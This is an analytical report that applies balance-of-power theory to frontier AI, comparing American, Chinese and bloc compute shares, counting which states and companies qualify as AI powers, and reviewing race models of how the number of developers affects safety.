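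Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who later wrote with Rendall, regarded deterrence as a promising alternative to racing. But in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they warned that it would become dangerously unstable if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, since only missile strikes would then be left. Other researchers would rather reduce the reason to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also rely on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), so that a state could withstand a rival's lead. Such resilience is closer to the survivable forces that Wohlstetter wanted than to a threat to sabotage the rival in time.

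### Actors beyond the two largest

The published debate is mostly about the United States and China. Abecassis explicitly excluded third parties from his analysis, although MAIM could work quite differently with more states. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that some experts expect two or three producers of the most advanced AI in 2035, while others expect dozens.

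Having more rivals on watch makes a bid for dominance harder to hide but false alarms more likely. Suppose each rival has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real bid and a 5 per cent chance each year of attacking a harmless project. One rival misses 40 per cent of real bids, while four acting independently miss fewer than 3 per cent. But the yearly risk of a mistaken attack rises from 5 to 19 per cent. Each of the four may also wait for another to act, since a successful attack protects them all but only the attacker risks retaliation.

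Mutual sabotage can also help a bystander. If C is a year behind A, and A and B set each other back eight months, C is then only four months behind A. Because they fear C, A and B might leave each other alone or sabotage C as well.

Weaker states that could not stop a monopoly themselves still benefit if China stops an American one or the United States stops a Chinese one, but they are less safe if neither superpower acts. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. MAIM may fail for a nuclear-armed state in that position just when it is most needed.

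States that can neither sabotage a leading project nor threaten nuclear retaliation cannot block it on their own. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, so that only rational actors make these decisions. MAIM could preserve a balance between the United States and China while both moved further ahead of everyone else. Other states would then need allies, or some control over the chip supply, to influence how the two used their lead.

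## Which AI actors count as powers

In AI, the closest thing to Kaplan's essential actor is an AI power, meaning a state, company or bloc that can build and run the most capable AI systems on its own. At the end of 2026, the United States meets this definition, China comes close, and no bloc meets it yet. Three to five companies also meet it if one ignores their dependence on governments and suppliers.

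The counts differ because an actor can have excellent models without owning much computing power ("compute"), or plenty of compute without freedom to choose its partners. Researchers usually measure compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work.

### States

Segal describes the AI world as currently bipolar in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2024, American organizations produced 40 notable models, Chinese organizations 15 and European organizations three.

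China has a weaker claim than the United States to count as a power. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap of between four and 14 months. In late 2026, *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, put the gap at six and a half months.

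Other measures make the gap look negligible. The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7 per cent apart in March, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave about 3 per cent in October. Stanford's figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any model.

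Under the chess rating formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small lead for a chat assistant. But votes on everyday questions may reveal little about ability in research or hacking, where a state would most want to be ahead.

The gap between the United States and China may be growing. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months as the United States tightens its controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs.

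A lag in months does not show how much weaker the follower is, because that also depends on the speed of progress. If the military or economic value of the best model doubles every year, a state seven months behind has models worth two-thirds as much as the leader's. If the value doubles every four months, its models are worth only 30 per cent as much.

China's share of compute depends on what one counts. Segal gives it 15 per cent in May 2025, against 75 per cent for the United States, but this covers only large clusters of chips that researchers know about. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out compute they rent abroad. It also leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at 660,000 H100 equivalents (with a range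 from 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of China's total. Adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to between 8 and 10 per cent.

More electricity alone will not close this gap. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that it cannot turn the surplus into useful compute without more advanced chips and memory.

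China's government is sovereign, but its AI companies rely heavily on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that these companies would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the American leaders closely. They learn from American models' outputs, use methods that American laboratories have already proved, and run many of their experiments on American chips.

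China shows signs of growing independence from American technology. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, at least in rated performance. Kaplan's rules require a power to choose its own alignment, which China can do. Cutting its remaining links with American technology would weaken it, but it would still choose its own side.

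No third state comes near the United States or China. Poleg, a writer who charts Epoch's data, finds that the two account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train notable models. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle AI powers. They hope to gain an advantage in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or data centres, and to benefit as much from using AI widely as others do from inventing it. He doubts that they can catch up if models continue to need huge amounts of energy, compute and capital, and doubts it even more if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly.

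Kaplan's term "essential actor" might cover some states that could not build a leading model, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features, so both leading states would be affected if either country changed sides. But Kaplan's essential actors were major powers, and Taiwan and the Netherlands have little room to change sides because they depend on the United States for their defence.

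### Companies

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, also have a great deal of compute. The table shows estimates of compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

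| Developer | Compute in use | 90% range | Main source of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its parent company, SpaceX |

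OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most compute, but their ranges overlap too much to show which had more. Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. The developers' compute has also changed quickly, and OpenAI's grew about seventeenfold in two years. Chinese developers are missing because the explorer began with the American companies its researchers knew best. The researchers still believe these five developers had the most compute in the world, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains.

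China has many more developers, most of them somewhat behind. Gul names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax, and newcomers such as Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi. Some lead in particular fields, as ByteDance does in video generation with Seedance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, when it came out. GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025.

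The number of Chinese companies that count as powers depends on how far behind the leader a power can be. None qualifies if a power must match the leader. If a power can lag by eight or nine months, Z.ai probably qualifies, and several others may. But their resources are far smaller. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

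Counting owners of compute instead of developers gives a different list. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. But according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft's and Amazon's own laboratories seem much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. The two companies therefore matter to the balance mostly as suppliers.

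### Suppliers and governments

A company can depend heavily on its suppliers. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google, one of its two main rivals, which makes it look less independent than a state with its own army. Google owned about five million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and its own laboratory used about a third of them. Google could triple that laboratory's compute without buying more chips, but it would have to turn away cloud customers, including Anthropic.

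The five developers in the table used about 30 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* likewise concludes that most of it probably goes elsewhere. A government or parent company could therefore shift a great deal of compute to a favoured project in an emergency, but a company that rents its chips could not.

Companies also answer to governments. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of Anthropic's models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, even while American forces were using its Claude model to support operations in Iran. According to Segal, the Pentagon apparently meant to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms.

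The dispute gives reasons both for and against counting AI companies as powers. Anthropic refused some of what the world's strongest military wanted, and the military went on using its product, so each side needed the other. But only the military could blacklist the other. A company has no territory or army, and its government can tax it, regulate it, block its exports or take it over. The relationship is clearer in China, where Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, although its interests and the companies' interests do not always match.

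Some analysts treat the largest technology companies as powers in their own right. Segal quotes the political analyst Ian Bremmer, who wrote that they exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Companies can set technical standards before governments do, and could cut a weaker state off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. They also understand the technology better than their regulators. Segal thinks a company that built superintelligence might be able to launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons to seize power.

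Both views can be right about different contests. A small country that depends on an American company's models may find the company as hard to resist as a foreign government. In a contest between the United States and China, however, companies are not free to choose sides. Export controls and security laws would make it very hard for Anthropic to join DeepSeek against OpenAI, and Anthropic does not seem to want to. It sided with the United States in a policy statement that called on the country and its allies to close loopholes in chip controls and stop large-scale distillation. Anthropic, which is an interested party, thinks these measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

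States that never separate count as one power in an analysis of possible alliances, and companies that cannot leave their government's side should be counted the same way. By this count, the American developers are one power and the Chinese developers are another. Having many developers still makes each country harder to eliminate as a power. Gul points out that China would remain at the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed badly, and that its companies compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals.

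### Blocs

Kaplan's bipolar models allowed only two large blocs. In 1961 the political scientist Roger Masters proposed adding a system of several blocs to Kaplan's six types. He considered a group of states a bloc to the extent that it acted as a unit in international relations, whatever institutions it had. He thought a rough nuclear balance was much more likely among regional blocs than among individual states, which were often too small to afford a secure nuclear force.

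Abecassis and others have made a similar argument about AI. In November 2025 Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, proposed that middle-sized economies, which they call "AI bridge powers", pool their compute, researchers and data to build frontier models together. Oxford University's AI governance initiative published the plan, whose 29 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. (Its first author, Adrien Abecassis, is not the David Abecassis who criticized MAIM.)

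They argue that a state that buys American or Chinese AI may lose access in a dispute or expose its data, while a state that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. They think national champions would not solve the problem, because each country would pay separately for much the same infrastructure and none would reach the frontier. They take CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as models for a joint effort.

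Other countries have far less known AI computing power than the United States. In October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in known clusters, China had 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies had 79,000 combined. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialized chips each by 2027. If each chip were worth 2.3 H100s, as Google's TPUv7 is, 500,000 of them would provide about 1.15 million H100 equivalents. Anthropic was already using slightly more than that at the end of 2025.

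Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with much less money. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 87 include people who have spent most of their careers in America and may not want to leave.

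The partnership would find it harder to become independent than to build good models. The plan depends on continued access to advanced chips, mostly from American companies, so Washington could limit what the partnership built. Many likely members are also American allies. Masters warned that when two blocs share a member, they are less able to choose partners to suit the needs of the moment. He compared this to the dynastic union of Austria and Spain under the Habsburgs, which made it harder for either branch of the family to oppose the other.

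Joining the partnership would not by itself make its member states one actor either. States can benefit greatly from a customs union or a joint laboratory without forming a bloc in Masters's sense. If each member could veto a decision to deploy a model or withhold it from a foreign government, a rival could block that decision by winning over just one of them. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed managers who can decide quickly under the members' oversight. That might work for building models, but governments would be much more reluctant to hand over decisions about war.

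### Where counts of three to six come from

Several published counts fall between three and six, but they count different things.

| Source | Count | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gul | 3 | American companies | Judgement of which ones compete at the frontier |
| Epoch AI | 5 | American developers | Compute in use |
| Epoch AI | 5 | American technology companies | Ownership of compute |
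| 80,000 Hours | 6 | Chinese AI companies | Those it considers leading, with no stated criterion |
| Abecassis and colleagues | 3 | The United States, China and a future partnership | Ability to develop frontier models independently |

The first four each cover a single country, and none addresses whether a company could choose its own allies. Adding Gul's three American companies to the six Chinese ones gives nine, well outside the range. The last is a count of states and blocs, but its third member does not exist yet.

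OpenAI, Google and Anthropic count as separate powers from the United States only if they could use their strength against the US government, or without its consent. Otherwise, adding them to the United States and China to reach four or five powers counts the same strength twice, because much of what makes the United States an AI power is the work of these companies.

### Training costs and open weights

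Boulding explained the number of powers by how large a state can grow and still work well. In AI, the pressure toward fewer and larger actors comes mainly from the cost of training a model, which, unlike the cost of serving it, stays the same however many people use it. A $6.6 billion training run comes to $66 per customer for 100 million customers and $6.60 for a billion.

Abecassis and colleagues project that sum for the leading training run in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. They expect the most expensive cluster of chips to cost $20.6 billion by then. They treat these figures as rough extrapolations, and some forecasts they cite are much higher. They conclude that frontier AI tends toward natural monopoly, a market in which one large supplier can serve everyone more cheaply than several can.

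The final training run is only part of the cost of competing at the frontier. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and in 2025 roughly half of its compute went to research and training. If that share holds, staying at the frontier already costs around $25 billion a year, roughly the total the European Union has committed to its AI factories.

Rising costs reduce the number of frontier developers only if they grow faster than the money available. Suppose six developers can afford to stay at the frontier now and the cost multiplies by 2.4 each year, as in the projection for training runs. If the money available doubles each year, fewer than three can afford it after four years. If the money triples each year, seven can afford it after one year. Large investments in recent years may have delayed the decline without preventing it.

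Following the leading AI developers costs much less than leading. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Z.ai's revenue that year was only $105 million, yet a later Z.ai model matched the best American systems of some months earlier. Economies of scale may therefore leave two or three leaders and a large group a few months behind them.

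A state that fears dependence on a rival may also fund its own AI developers at a loss, as it funds an army. So while the United States and China distrust each other, economic pressure alone is unlikely to reduce the number of AI powers below two, though a sudden technical lead could.

Open-weight models increase the number of actors that can use advanced AI more than the number that count as powers. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models, which include many of the best open ones, have an average lag of seven months on the same index, but that average goes back to 2023. On either figure, a country without a leading developer can run a model that would have been among the world's best less than a year earlier.

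Abecassis and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on open models. Some licences, such as the one for Meta's Llama, forbid most military uses. Governments may also stop developers from releasing weights once models become useful for building weapons. The licence is the lesser problem, because a state in danger would probably ignore the terms and nobody can delete a copy it has already downloaded. An end to new releases would matter much more, because most countries that run open models cannot train the next model themselves.

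## Whether three to six AI powers would be enough

Most published counts of AI actors fall between three and six, and balance-of-power theories disagree about whether each number in that range would be enough. The theories also assume conditions that hold only partly for AI. One state already has more computing power, the most common measure of AI strength, than all the others combined, so the number of other states hardly matters.

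### The thresholds side by side

The table applies four tests to systems of two to six nearly equal AI powers. Under the replacement test, an alliance that loses a member must be able to choose between two outsiders. In the elimination model, where any majority can remove everyone else, a system of three powers can last, and the next larger system that can last has seven.

| AI powers | Kaplan's minimum | Choice of two replacement allies | Wagner's game | Elimination model |
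|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fails | Fails | Can be stable | Fails |
| 3 | Fails | Fails | Can be stable, and in one sense the most stable | Lasts |
| 4 | Fails | Fails | Can be stable | Fails |
| 5 | Passes | Passes | Can be stable | Fails |
| 6 | Passes | Passes | Outside Wagner's result | Fails |

No number passes all four tests. Five does best, but two of the tests it passes may not be independent, since the choice of replacement allies is probably the best reason for Kaplan's figure. Four does worse than three. If there were already three AI powers, a government that wanted a balance would therefore gain nothing from a fourth by these tests unless a fifth was likely to follow.

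None of the tests was designed for AI. Wagner's result is for constant-sum systems, in which one power can gain only what others lose. AI powers mostly grow by building, and the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Conquest would also work differently, because an attacker that bombs a datacentre gains no chips and a thief who copies a model leaves the original with its owner. In Wagner's game, a power turns on its ally when it sees the ally seizing territory, but a power that outgrows the others by buying chips gives them no such moment to react.

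### National shares of computing power

Niou and Ordeshook's survival condition can be applied to unequal powers. A power meets it if at least one coalition needs that power for a majority. The figures below use computing power as a proxy for strength. This measure leaves out armies, nuclear weapons, researchers and the quality of algorithms, but several groups estimate it regularly in a common unit.

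| Measure | Date | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | about 10% |
| Known clusters in the United States, China and the rest of the G7 | October 2025 | 78% | 17% | 6% |
| AI chips, by the owner's home country | End of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | at most 24% |

The March 2025 estimates come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the October shares from Abecassis and colleagues, and the ownership shares from Epoch AI, which counted only the five largest American owners.

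The United States has more than half in every row, so no other state meets the survival condition, regardless of how many other states there are.

The estimates would have to be badly wrong to change this result. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, so a single additional system can noticeably change the shares. But even if it captured 20 per cent of American performance and only 10 per cent of everyone else's, the United States would still have 60 per cent of the corrected total.

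The shares have changed quickly. China had about 20 per cent at the start of 2019 and about 40 per cent at the start of 2022. If the later figure was right, the United States had at most 60 per cent then and was much closer to losing its majority. But the researchers were unsure whether China's rise was real or came from gaps in their data.

Other countries are also building compute, but they need to build faster than the United States to catch up. By 2027 the European Union's planned gigafactories might provide slightly more compute than the known American clusters had in October 2025. If the American clusters grow at the world rate of 3.3 times a year, they will have about eleven times their October 2025 compute by October 2027.

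It is also hard to tell which country's strength a datacentre adds to. Epoch AI lists a campus planned for Abu Dhabi by 2030 at about 20 million H100 equivalents, a very rough figure but more than Stanford HAI counted worldwide. The Emirati company G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies. The campus would make the United Arab Emirates a serious candidate for a third AI power if the country could take control of the chips in a crisis, but it would add to the American share if the American companies could shut them down.

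### Other ways to measure strength

Twice as much compute may not make a state twice as strong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses a model in which a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its pace. If strength likewise grows with the square root of compute, then compute shares of 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for a third power become strength shares of 55, 25 and 20. The United States would narrowly lose its majority if three equal powers split the last tenth of compute, but all three would have to join China to outweigh it.

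Measuring power by the lags between the best models gives a less lopsided distribution. Suppose that China is seven months behind the United States and a third power is 14 months behind. If the value of the best model doubles every year, the United States has 47 per cent of the three powers' total, and all three meet the survival condition. If the value doubles every four months, the American share is 72 per cent, which is too large for the other two to balance.

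### Company shares

The five American developers are much closer to parity. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 28 per cent of their combined compute, Google DeepMind 26, Anthropic 19, Meta 16 and SpaceXAI 10. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the only pair with a majority. The other six minimal winning coalitions each combine one of those two companies with two of the three smaller ones. Every company belongs to four of the seven coalitions, so SpaceXAI has as many useful partnerships as OpenAI, which has nearly three times its compute.

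All five therefore meet the survival condition, though SpaceXAI's position is not completely secure. If OpenAI's compute was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and Google DeepMind's was at the top, no coalition would need SpaceXAI. Both extremes at once are unlikely, but an earlier Epoch AI estimate gave Google DeepMind slightly under half of Google's compute, much more than the third in the later figures.

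The elimination model gives a different result for the same shares. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together have 52 per cent and could remove OpenAI and Anthropic. They would then be safe from one another, because Google DeepMind has slightly less compute than the other two combined. The margin is under 2 per cent, so if Google DeepMind's compute is actually 2 per cent higher than estimated, Anthropic takes Meta's place among the survivors. Real companies cannot conquer one another, but the example shows how unreliable the elimination model's predictions are when strength is uncertain.

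The five companies are also less separate than the calculation assumes. If Google could use its position as a supplier to direct Anthropic's choices, the pair would have 45 per cent, and only OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI together could outweigh them. SpaceX now rents some of its compute to both Anthropic and Google. If the American government can decide how all five use their chips, the balance depends on the national shares instead.

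### Conditions other than number

States are not roughly equal in compute, though the American developers are roughly at parity with one another. The gap between states may widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The gap between states' best models is smaller, and a state may be able to do a great deal of damage with a model that is several months old.

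It is unknown whether AI powers would have limited aims, because no state has yet won a decisive lead and had to decide how to use it. American chip policy is weak evidence that they would. According to Epoch AI, after tighter controls stopped Nvidia's official sales of its H20 chip to China, the company was preparing by April 2026 to sell the more powerful H200 there. A government set on eliminating a rival would not allow such sales, but commercial pressure explains them at least as well as any wish to preserve China as a future partner. Weaker states have more reason to worry, because a leading state could cut off their access to AI and, as Abecassis and colleagues warn, impose worse terms of trade. A state could survive such treatment and still be unable to oppose the leader.

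The United States and China choose their own alignments, but at the frontier each has only the other to bargain with. Companies are losing what freedom they had to choose theirs. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, says that in 2025 AI companies sought military contracts and presented themselves as supporting their government's aims. These close ties make other governments want suppliers of their own, which could eventually produce more independent powers. For now, nearly all the AI powers depend on chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, according to Stanford HAI, so a state that changed sides might lose its supply.

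Strength is partly visible, since governments can see large datacentres and outside researchers can estimate chip sales from company accounts. But Epoch AI's highest estimate for Google DeepMind is about two and a half times its lowest, and its analysis of trade data is consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Errors of this size do not affect the American majority, but they would matter a great deal among powers as close in strength as the five companies.

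Slow change is the condition that AI meets least well. But growth alone does not upset a balance, because the powers' shares stay the same if everyone's compute triples. If OpenAI's compute kept quadrupling every year while the other four developers' compute grew at the world rate of 3.3 times a year, OpenAI would need nearly five years to have more compute than the other four combined, which would leave them time to respond.

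A lead in research could become decisive much faster. Gan's model covers AI progress from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the second half of the progress takes only the last three, because better AI speeds up the research. A rival on the same path but three months behind would be halfway when the leader finished. A rival seven months behind, the average lag of Chinese models, would be about a quarter of the way. These figures describe a scenario, and Gan's scale for progress is a matter of definition, but they illustrate why a lag of a few months could leave the other powers no time to form an alliance.

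### More developers and a more dangerous race

A balance of power needs several strong actors, but more actors may also mean a faster and less careful race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model, each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions. Each team then chooses how much of that speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

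The teams also differ from a single careful developer in what the model calls enmity. This ranges from zero, where a team does not mind who wins as long as nothing goes wrong, to one, where it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5, meaning that each values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own. Safety runs from 0, where disaster is certain, to 1, where there is no risk. If the leader chooses safety of 0.5, the runner-up can overtake it with safety of just under 0.3. It will do so, because it prefers a nearly 30 per cent chance of winning safely to a 50 per cent chance of a rival's safe victory. The leader can prevent this by cutting its own safety to 0.4. In general, it can stay ahead with safety of up to its lead divided by the enmity.

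More teams make the race more dangerous because the two best are likely to be closer in capability. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is one and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum. The percentages follow from these assumptions, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman did not report them.

| Teams | Chance of disaster, maximum capability 1 | Chance of disaster, maximum capability 4 |
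|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 32% |
| 4 | 80% | 39% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 6 | 86% | 50% |

When capability varies more between teams, leads are longer and the race is safer, but the number of teams matters more. There is no threshold at five teams or any other number. A sixth team far behind the two leaders does no harm, because the leader's safety depends only on how close the runner-up is.

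The leader can be careful only if it has a large lead, which a balance of power is supposed to prevent. Five equal AI powers would come close to Kaplan's ideal, but they would also be the worst case in this model, taking no precautions unless enmity was zero. A third power too far behind to affect the race would not make it more dangerous, but it could not help restrain the leader either.

Gan adds a reason why the number of laboratories matters even when they are equal. In his model, each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, which is a third with three laboratories and a sixth with six. He concludes that more laboratories make each one race harder, provided the industry's total danger at a given pace does not depend on how many there are. If each new laboratory brings its own danger instead, each may slow down somewhat, but the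 total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

Gan's main example has three laboratories. If they race, they finish the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as assumptions from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose that speed. His contribution is to estimate how much of the speed comes from competition. If there were no prize for arriving first, over 90 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule would disappear. The figure falls to 69 per cent if the assumed risk at full speed is 25 per cent.

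Gan mentions two related models from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, a high risk of disaster rules out endless racing, while a low risk sustains it. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This conflicts with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, who found that teams run greater risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. Better monitoring might therefore help an agreement to hold but make an unregulated race worse.

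### Tests and replies

*Racing to the Precipice* models a single choice, while later work lets developers adjust as the race goes on. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need a certain number of steps to win. Those that follow safety procedures give up some payoff and move more slowly. Those that ignore the procedures move faster but risk a setback to themselves, and the risk grows the more often they ignore them.

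*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a game of this kind on 338 people, matched in pairs. In each round, a participant could choose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. After five rounds, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

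The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. However, an Unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe in the next round, and participants who had fallen behind took more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers found the last two patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the evidence for them is weaker than a confirmed prediction would be.

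Nobody has run this experiment with three or more players. If its results carry over to larger races, more competitors would probably make matters worse, because only one can lead and each has more rivals whose recklessness it might copy. But a player with five rivals might pay less attention to each, as Deutsch and Singer expected of governments.

Rendall and colleagues worry more about the least cautious developer than about the average one. They call a race among several powers "global Russian roulette" because a developer that ignores safety may finish first and decide the outcome for everyone. As in the unit veto system, each new actor would raise the chance that someone gambles, even if the others were as careful as before.

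One reply is that the race is not inevitable, however many powers there are. *Against racing to AGI* disputes the common view that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the gains, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If so, a state may serve its own interests better by holding back. The reply is strongest for two states that watch each other closely, because with six, a state that holds back has to influence five others.

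A different remedy follows from Gan's model. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. The laboratories would then slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there were. Real open releases are slower and less complete, and they also reach foreign rivals. A speed limit on every laboratory would work too, but when only one holds back, Gan finds that the others slow down only part of the way. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and audits. It does not limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan expects no effect on the race.

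### Arguments for and against a world of several AI powers

Abecassis and colleagues make the most direct case for a third AI power by proposing a partnership of middle-sized economies. They assume that two independent powers are too few for everyone else, but do not claim that three would balance one another. By their figures, China and the rest of the G7 together have only 22 per cent of compute, so the partnership could not give China a majority against the United States. The partnership might still gain something as a third supplier. A small state that can buy from three sellers can refuse one of them, even if the three could not restrain each other in a war.

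Chatham House argues that the AI industry may become multipolar without anyone planning it. Military spending could support new companies in Europe, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine, and governments may pay more or accept less mature systems to avoid foreign suppliers. A fall in the value of AI companies might also shift attention from the most expensive models to cheaper, open ones. The paper distinguishes the race to build the best AI from the races to spread it and to find uses for it, and expects smaller countries to do better in the last two. It calls its conclusions "inevitably speculative" and doesn't specify a number of powers. Success in spreading and using AI would produce many capable users rather than more states that can build the best models themselves.

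Segal is interested in the balance among states, but he also wants a predictable balance between AI companies and the government inside the United States, and he thinks none exists. A government that overreached might slow innovation and lead foreign partners to distrust American technology. Several strong companies could check the government in a way that a single company could not, which is a reason to want more developers even if they add nothing to the international balance. He does not discuss how many companies that would take.

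In Brandt and Segal's survey, 46 per cent of experts expected that in 2035 frontier AI would still be with two or three actors, and 54 per cent expected that it would have spread to dozens. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 100 between these outcomes, and only 10 per cent chose a score between 40 and 60. The survey therefore provides little evidence about a world of four to six AI powers, the range where Kaplan's threshold would matter. Most of the 362 responses came from North America. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

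More than 60 per cent of respondents thought that a serious accident, or a government's takeover of a leading laboratory, would leave fewer actors at the frontier. Just over half expected the same from a conflict between the United States and China. More than 65 per cent thought that a major open-source release, or a coalition of developing countries that pooled their compute, would increase the number. If the respondents are right about accidents, a careless race among many developers could cause an accident that leaves only a few.
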